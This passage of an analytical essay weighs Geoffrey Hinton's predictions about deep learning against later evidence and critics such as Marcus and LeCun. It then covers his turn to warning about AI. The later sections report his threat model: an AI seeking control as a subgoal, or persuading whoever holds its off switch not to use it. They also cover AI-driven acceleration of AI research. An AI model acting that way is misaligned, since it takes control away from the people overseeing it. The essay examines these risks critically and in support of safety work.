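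*Testing GLOM's ability to infer wholes from ambiguous parts* (2022) describes a simplified version that handled arrangements of ellipses and did form such islands. Nobody has turned GLOM into a widely used system. In *Modern GLOM*, Modi and Rawat wrote in October 2026 that an implementation had "continued to remain elusive", and they left measurements of their own attempt for a later paper. They also recalled finding islands of agreement inside an ordinary transformer trained only to recognise videos, though they no longer think transformers naturally encode the whole hierarchy.

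Image recognition kept improving without capsules or GLOM. The 2020 claim required some breakthroughs but not these, so this isn't evidence against it. But it does show that Hinton was better at judging the general direction than at picking the next step.

### How far off he thought it was

In 2018 Hinton told Ford that it would be "quite a long time" before networks reasoned as well as people. He expected them to be much better than people at interpreting medical images, for example, while still much worse at reasoning about them. He also expected communities of systems that learned from one another, rather than a single general-purpose machine like Commander Data in Star Trek. When Ford asked how long it would be before a machine could pass for human through two hours of wide-ranging conversation, Hinton said 10 to 100 years, with a very small chance of it happening before the end of the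 next decade.

By 2022 he was joking to Philippakis and Wiltschko that he always believed success was about five years away. He thought one missing piece was "fast weights", connections that change quickly and then fade, which would give a network a working memory. In the sentence "John dislikes Bill because he was rude to Mary", a network might process the clause "he was rude to Mary" with the same units it uses for the whole sentence. It would then have to store the whole sentence elsewhere while it processes the clause. Fast weights could store it, but they are poorly suited to existing chips, and the field has mostly relied on transformers, which can access earlier words directly.

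### Marcus and the case for symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, Hinton's most persistent critic, argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He cited the capsule paper as a sign that Hinton was beginning to think so too.

Marcus's central argument is older, and is clearest in an example from his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. A simple network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so all end in 0. It is then given 1111. A person who has seen 1010 go to 1010 and 0110 go to 0110 will infer the rule "copy the input" and answer 1111. The network answers 1110, because the correct last digit in training was always 0, so the weights leading to that digit were never trained to copy. Marcus argued that a mind needs operations like this rule, which apply to any input, including inputs unlike the examples.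 He wanted to keep deep learning as part of hybrid systems, in which networks handle perception and symbolic programs handle rules.

Hinton is dismissive of hybrid systems. In his interview with Ford, he compared people who build them to a carmaker that concedes the merits of electric motors and then uses one to inject petrol into the engine. He replied directly to Marcus in the conversation with Mitchell. He said Marcus had written around 2015 that networks might recognise objects but would never do language, because language involves novel sentences. Hinton's answer was that networks "were already doing it."

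That is a good answer to the claim as Hinton reports it, but it only partly answers the copying example, which concerns inputs that differ systematically from the training data. A better answer to that problem is to change the network's design. The simple network has separate weights for each digit, whereas a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so what it learns about copying in one place can carry over to another. Marcus had identified a real fault, but researchers could at least partly fix it while still using deep learning.

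Marcus has since shifted his emphasis towards money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argued in November that language models are unreliable and expensive to train and run, and that even if they improve, they "may not improve fast enough" to justify the trillions invested. He may be right, but deep learning could still do what Hinton said it would even if investors lost a fortune.

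### LeCun and the limits of language

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, makes the narrower objection that language models will not reach human-level intelligence, because text carries too little information about the physical world. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and taken in around 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, about fifty times as much data as the text used to train the largest models of the time.

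He also argued, in a talk at New York University in March 2023, that producing text one word at a time lets errors build up. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* words is still on course is:

P = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per word, the chance of making no errors is 37% after 100 words and about 0.004% after 1,000. The formula is correct if errors are independent and can't be undone. The second condition fails when a model goes back and corrects a mistake, which recent models often do.

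In a 2022 paper, LeCun proposed an alternative, a network that learns from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next. It predicts a vector describing the important features of the outcome and ignores details such as the movement of every leaf. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds such systems. Because these systems are also neural networks that learn by backpropagation, Hinton's 2020 claim would not be refuted even if LeCun were entirely right about language models.

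### Training models to reason

The clearest candidate for the breakthrough Hinton asked for was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, a language model trained to reason at length before answering. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the two stages of training that are now standard. A model learns to predict text in pretraining, then learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code through reinforcement learning.

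For a mathematics problem, the second stage works roughly as follows. The model writes sixteen attempts, each with its working, and a program checks the final answers. If four are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights to make the text of the right attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to those differences. Over many problems, habits that lead to right answers, such as checking a step or trying another approach, become more common, although nobody tells the model how to reason.

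The Chinese company DeepSeek published a test of this in January 2025. Its researchers trained a pretrained model further using only reinforcement learning, with no worked examples from people. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt on AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The effect may also be visible across the field. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* combines many tests into one index. The best score on that index rose nearly twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch notes that this roughly coincides with the spread of reasoning models, though the timing alone cannot prove that they caused it.

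This fits Hinton's forecast well in one respect. He asked for a way to make vectors reason, and a neural network learned to do it by adjusting its weights. In 2018 he expected reasoning to come late, which was too pessimistic. His view of symbols also needs some amendment. He had told Philippakis and Wiltschko that words are found only in the inputs and outputs, but a reasoning model writes words and reads them back as inputs thousands of times before it answers. It computes each step with vectors and uses a string of symbols to connect the steps of the argument. Hinton could fairly reply that people also reason this way with pencil and paper.

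### New ideas or more scale?

Hinton's other condition was a massive increase in scale, which happened by at least one measure, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶. That is up to about 320 times as many as GPT-3, not far from the factor of 571 in Hinton's comparison, though he was counting parameters.

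Yet Kaplan says that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for the same computing power, has contributed more than scale to recent gains in capabilities. He was the lead author of the 2020 paper that made the case for scale by showing how predictably language models improve as they grow. He still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods.

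His account supports Hinton's view that size would not be enough. It gives less support to the idea of a few great breakthroughs, because algorithmic progress includes many small improvements. Apart from reasoning, the strongest candidate for a great breakthrough since 2020 is the use of human ratings to train chatbots. These two are fewer than Hinton's phrase "quite a few" suggests. Hinton told Mitchell that OpenAI had realised a fraction of a million examples of human feedback would make a model behave much better, when one might have expected to need 100 million.

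### What the systems of 2026 can do

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the goal and how to reach it. It is a fair test of Marcus's worry about unfamiliar problems. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

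Long tasks test LeCun's argument about errors. The evaluation group METR times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put this length at up to 27 hours for public models, on mostly software tasks. In March 2025 it was about an hour. A model has to produce a very large amount of text to complete a task that long, so either its error rate is now tiny or it corrects most of its errors. Employers still expect professionals to succeed much more than half the time.

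The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is a large gain in thirteen months, but the model still fell short on most of the projects, all of which a person could do at a computer.

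The evidence that deep learning will do "everything" is weakest for motor control. In 2020 Hinton called motor control very important and said that deep networks were getting good at it. His example was a Google system that could open a drawer, take out a block and say what it was doing, and he thought it would be hard to deny that such a machine understood its own actions. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a network called π0.5 that controlled a wheeled robot as it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not encountered in training. The company also said that the network often made mistakes, both in deciding what to do and in moving. Its successes are good evidence that deep learning can handle movement, but the robot is still far less dexterous than an ordinary adult.

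### Is it still deep learning?

Many of these systems combine a neural network with other tools. They run programs, search the web and use proof checkers, which are symbolic programs that test every step of a mathematical argument against fixed rules. Marcus could say that these are the hybrid systems he asked for.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, with two systems that relied on symbolic programs. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in a formal language, and a proof checker supplied the reward during training and verified the final proofs. A year later a version of DeepMind's Gemini model reached the gold-medal standard, writing its proofs in ordinary English without a checker. This shows that a network can do mathematics at this level without a checker, but not that checkers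 are no help, because the later model was stronger in other ways too.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) makes the best recent case for symbols. Its program, AlexNot, contains no neural network. AlexNot searches for short programs that explain the examples in a puzzle, and it solved 13.33% of a public set from ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. Combined with the neural network that had won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger conclude that the two approaches work better together than alone.

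That seems right under the contest's tight limits on computing. But refuting Hinton would require finding an ability that hand-written rules can supply and networks cannot learn. Solving these puzzles is not such an ability, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot's advantage is that it costs only about $0.000035 a puzzle.

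## Why Hinton turned to warning about AI, 2023 to 2026

In 2015, the year he forecast that computers would gain common sense within a decade, Hinton was not worried that they would take over. He told The New Yorker that he expected superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, "no sooner than 2070". He was more worried about governments, and told The Guardian that year that he was less afraid of killer robots than of helping the US National Security Agency spy on people. He later called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks" on a New Yorker podcast.

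Even in 2015, though, Hinton thought that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, and that is still half of his case for alarm. His view of how soon this would matter changed the most.

### The changing dates

In March 2023 Hinton told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that it might now take 20 or less. At the beginning of May he left Google after ten years, saying he wanted to talk about the technology's dangers without having to consider the effect on the company, which he thought had acted responsibly. He has since added that he was getting old and wanted to watch more Netflix. The New York Times reported that part of him regretted his life's work, but by November he had told Rothman (2023), for the New Yorker profile *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that he didn't.

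His estimates since 2015 do not all refer to the same thing:

| Date | What he was forecasting | Estimate | Years implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Superintelligence | No sooner than 2070 | 2070 or later |
| March 2023 | General-purpose AI | 20 years or less | By 2043 |
| May 2023 | AI more intelligent than people | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 |
| August 2025 | General intelligence | 5 to 20 years | 2030 to 2045 |
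| June 2026 | AI that matches Einstein | Within 20 years, maybe not in the next few | By 2046 |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | Perhaps within a few years | Around 2030 |

The June 2026 estimate comes from Fortune (2026). The November one comes from an interview on the PBS programme Firing Line, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) translated in *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026).

His forecast changed most between 2015 and 2023, when his earliest date moved about four decades earlier. "A few years" from late 2026 is near the early end of the range he gave in May 2023. That estimate is harder to reconcile with what he said five months before, since a superintelligence would presumably have to match Einstein at physics. Either he changed his mind quickly or he uses these terms loosely.

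He has also given shorter periods that are not forecasts of superintelligence. In October 2026 he said there might be only one or two years left to prepare by setting up regulation and safety testing, according to *“AI教父”辛顿最新警告* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu).

### Forward-Forward and mortal computation

Chatbots were part of the reason Hinton turned to warning about AI in 2023. He once sent Fox News the one-line email "Fox News is an oxy moron" and asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. When he pointed out the space before "moron", it suggested that Fox News was addictive, like the painkiller OxyContin. Rothman writes that this astonished him. Hinton also had technical reasons, and the first came from his attempt to make computers learn more like brains.

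Backpropagation needs an exact account of what every unit did, so that the program can work backwards through the layers. A digital computer can supply one. A brain probably can't, and neither can a chip whose analog components all behave slightly differently. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a paper from December 2022, Hinton proposed a method that never works backwards. The network receives real examples and fake ones, such as a picture of a handwritten 7 with the label "7" and the same picture with the label "3". Each layer adjusts its own weights so that its units become more active for real examples and less active for fake ones. It measures this activity by adding up the squares of its units' outputs, and turns the total into a probability that the example is real:

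P(real) = σ(*y*₁² + *y*₂² + … + *y*ₙ² − θ)

Here θ is a threshold, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If three units have outputs of 2, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 5. With a threshold of 3, the probability that the example is real is σ(5 − 3), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the layer's weights to raise this probability if the example is real and lower it if it is fake.

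The method reached an error rate of 1.36% on handwritten digits, about the same as backpropagation, but it needed 60 passes through the training data compared with about 20 for backpropagation. It did somewhat worse than backpropagation on small colour photographs. Hinton concluded that it was unlikely to replace backpropagation where electrical power was plentiful.

He hoped to use such methods on chips that store each weight physically, in how well a component conducts electricity. He told Rothman that this could cut power use from a megawatt to thirty watts. But nobody could copy the weights to another chip. Each machine would have to learn for itself and would lose its knowledge when it broke, so Hinton called this "mortal computing". People can store digital weights indefinitely and run them on any suitable computer.

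This work led Hinton to suspect that digital networks learn better than brains do. Part of his inference is weak, because his failure to find a brain-like method that matched backpropagation may only show that nobody yet understands how the brain learns. The advantage digital networks gain from copying does not depend on how brains learn, and it matters more.

### More knowledge in fewer connections

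Hinton's second reason was how much knowledge language models hold for their size. In May 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that they had "half a trillion, a trillion at most" connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion. He said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, nevertheless held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. Even if it held only a hundred times more, with a hundredth of the connections, it would hold 10,000 times as much per connection. Hinton took this as a sign that backpropagation might be a much better learning method than the brain's.

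These numbers are rough. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, and "knowing more" here mostly means knowing more facts. The brain also needs connections for seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. But even if only 1% of the brain's connections stored facts, the model would still have a hundredfold advantage.

The more serious objection is that models need far more data than people do. If a person hears and reads about 10 million words a year, the total by age 30 is 300 million. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion fragments of text, a thousand times as many, and later models trained on trillions. If a model trains on thousands of times as much text as a person takes in but gains hundreds of times as much knowledge, it learns less from each word.

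Hinton answered that people seem to learn quickly because they already know a lot when they start. A trained model can also learn a new task from a few examples, so the fair comparison is between an adult and a trained model. This is a good point about learning new tasks, but it does not explain why the original training took so much text. LeCun calculated that a young child takes in more data through the eyes than a model gets from text. This narrows the gap between people and models, although few of the facts in question can be learned by looking.

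Brains and models seem to be good at different things. Models have far fewer connections than brains but learn from vastly more experience. Backpropagation seems to be very good at packing a lot of knowledge into relatively few connections, but it is better than the brain's way of learning only while there is plenty of data. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which Hinton co-wrote, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) expect internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning can get around this in mathematics and coding, but it's less clear how well it will work in fields such as biology, where checking an answer may take a slow experiment.

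### Copies that share what they learn

The third and strongest reason is that many identical copies of a digital network can each study different data and then pool the results. The blog post *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes him as saying that the copies can "change all their weights by the average of what everybody wants".

Take a single weight of 0.50 in three copies of a network. One copy studies medical text and calculates that the weight should rise by 0.03. Another studies law and wants to lower it by 0.01, and the last studies computer code and wants to raise it by 0.04. The average change is:

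(0.03 − 0.01 + 0.04) ÷ 3 = 0.02

All three copies set the weight to 0.52 and do the same for every other weight. Each copy has now learned something from all three subjects, though it studied only one.

People have to share knowledge through language, which is much slower than sending updates between networks. A ten-word sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information. An update to a network with a trillion weights, each stored in 16 bits, can carry 16 trillion bits, as much information as 160 billion such sentences. Speaking that many sentences nonstop, at one every five seconds, would take about 25,000 years.

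This comparison overstates the machines' advantage because it counts bits rather than useful knowledge. Much of an update is redundant. In 2017 Yujun Lin and colleagues compressed updates by up to 600 times without losing accuracy, which would still leave the equivalent of about 270 million sentences. A sentence like "The bridge is out" can also change a whole journey with only a few bits, because the listener already knows so much.

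Averaging works when the copies start with the same weights and combine their changes often. If they train separately for long enough, the average of their weights may be worse than any of them. Networks with different designs can't average their weights at all, but one can still teach another through distillation, which Hinton helped to develop. The teacher network supplies probabilities for all the possible answers instead of just the right one. Hinton told Rothman this was like an art teacher saying that a painting is a Titian, but one with a lot of Raphael in it.

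Developers already train large models by spreading the data over thousands of chips and averaging the resulting changes to the model, so one model can learn from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. However, the copies that people talk to do not usually pool what they learn from each conversation. Hinton's argument is a good explanation of how AI could come to know more than people, but not of when it will reason better than they do.

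### Why he now says a few years

On Firing Line, Hinton gave a different reason for his latest estimate. He had talked to people at the big technology companies and found them very worried that superintelligence was only a few years away. They know about models outsiders haven't tried, but their companies also benefit when investors expect rapid progress. He also said AI had begun to work on improving AI.

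Public evidence supports that last point. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite Anthropic's figures on its own research and development. AI did 1% of this work by itself, with only broad human oversight, in March 2026 and 26% by August.

Whether this leads to a runaway acceleration depends partly on *r*, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and *r* is 1.5. Doubling the total effort then makes the software 2.8 times as efficient, so the same computers can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. Doubling the total effort again requires twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 71% of the time the previous doubling took. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

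Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But limited computing power might well slow it, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments must grow in step with the largest models, the limited data available suggest that software improvements alone could not cause such an explosion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. "A few years" is therefore a reasonable possibility to plan for, but not yet a well-supported forecast.

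### Why a smarter AI might take control

Hinton's case for danger starts with his claim that a useful AI has to set its own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards whatever people ask for. More control helps with almost any goal, he told Rothman, so a capable system may seek it even if nobody intended that. In Ma (2026), *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, he gives the example of an AI asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide in order to live better, but it might still take control from them to get the job done.

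Hinton also argues that people may not be able to stop a superintelligence. In an interview with GZERO Media (2025), he said that smarter things tend to be in charge of less smart ones. His one exception is a baby, whose mother cares about it enough to let it influence her. He doesn't trust an off switch, because a superintelligence could persuade whoever held the switch not to use it.

LeCun told Rothman that the wish to dominate comes from testosterone, not intelligence, and that it should be relatively easy to give AI systems objectives that fit ours. The first point misses Hinton's argument that an AI with no wish to dominate could still seek control because it would help achieve another goal. Their disagreement is over the second point. If developers can reliably make an AI want what people want, including for people to stay in charge, then it should pick subgoals consistent with that.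 Hinton thinks nobody yet knows how to make an AI want this reliably.

His appeal to past cases is weaker than it looks. Less clever people often manage cleverer ones, though he would reply that the gap with superintelligence will be far larger. The familiar examples also all involve animals and people, whose motives come from evolution, while AI gets its motives from training. The examples are therefore a reason for caution but a poor guide to how likely an AI takeover is.

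### The 10% to 20% estimate

In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within three decades. Earlier that year he had said that his own estimate was above 50%, but that he gave a lower one because other experts were less worried.

In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attacked Hinton's estimate of the risk from AI on Ezra Klein's podcast. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he said, adding that the figure was "not grounded on science" (Constantin 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). *Enough predictions* (Scribner 2026) describes the figure as the chance of societal collapse, a much broader outcome than extinction.

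Huang's first claim is false. Hinton was wrong about radiologists' jobs, but right that computers would soon hold natural conversations. Huang has a point about the figure, because there is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Hinton had largely conceded this a month earlier, when he told CNN that such estimates were a "wild guess".

Hinton replied in October that he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, you wouldn't get on. He is right that a risk can be worth acting on before anyone can measure it. But the comparison assumes the 10% figure, which Huang disputes. It also fits Hinton's own advice badly, because staying off the bus would mean stopping AI development, and he wants development to continue under regulation, which he compares to a steering wheel rather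 than a brake.

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, makes a more careful criticism. She agrees that AI poses urgent risks, but thinks that talk of extinction exaggerates them and is a poor basis for policy. When the host of Firing Line raised this with Hinton, he contrasted experts who had left AI companies to warn the public with company owners who say there is nothing to worry about. That is a fair reason to distrust some of the owners, but it doesn't answer Li, who doesn't claim that AI is safe. He could have replied that independent testing before release would help with the risk of extinction as well as the risks she accepts.

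### What Hinton proposes

In 2023 Hinton declined to sign a petition for a six-month pause in AI research, because China would not stop. When Rothman asked what people should do instead, he said, "I don't know." He now has several answers. Since 2025 he has argued that developers should give AI something like "maternal instincts", so that it cares about people even when it is far more intelligent than they are. He thinks this is possible but admits there is very little research on how to do it. In the meantime, he wants companies to prove to independent evaluators that a powerful model is safe before they release it, much as drug companies must with a new medicine. In an open letter in October 2026, he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures. He makes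 his case to the general public in *Smarter Than Us*, his book with Patchen Barss, which is due to be published on 26 January 2027.
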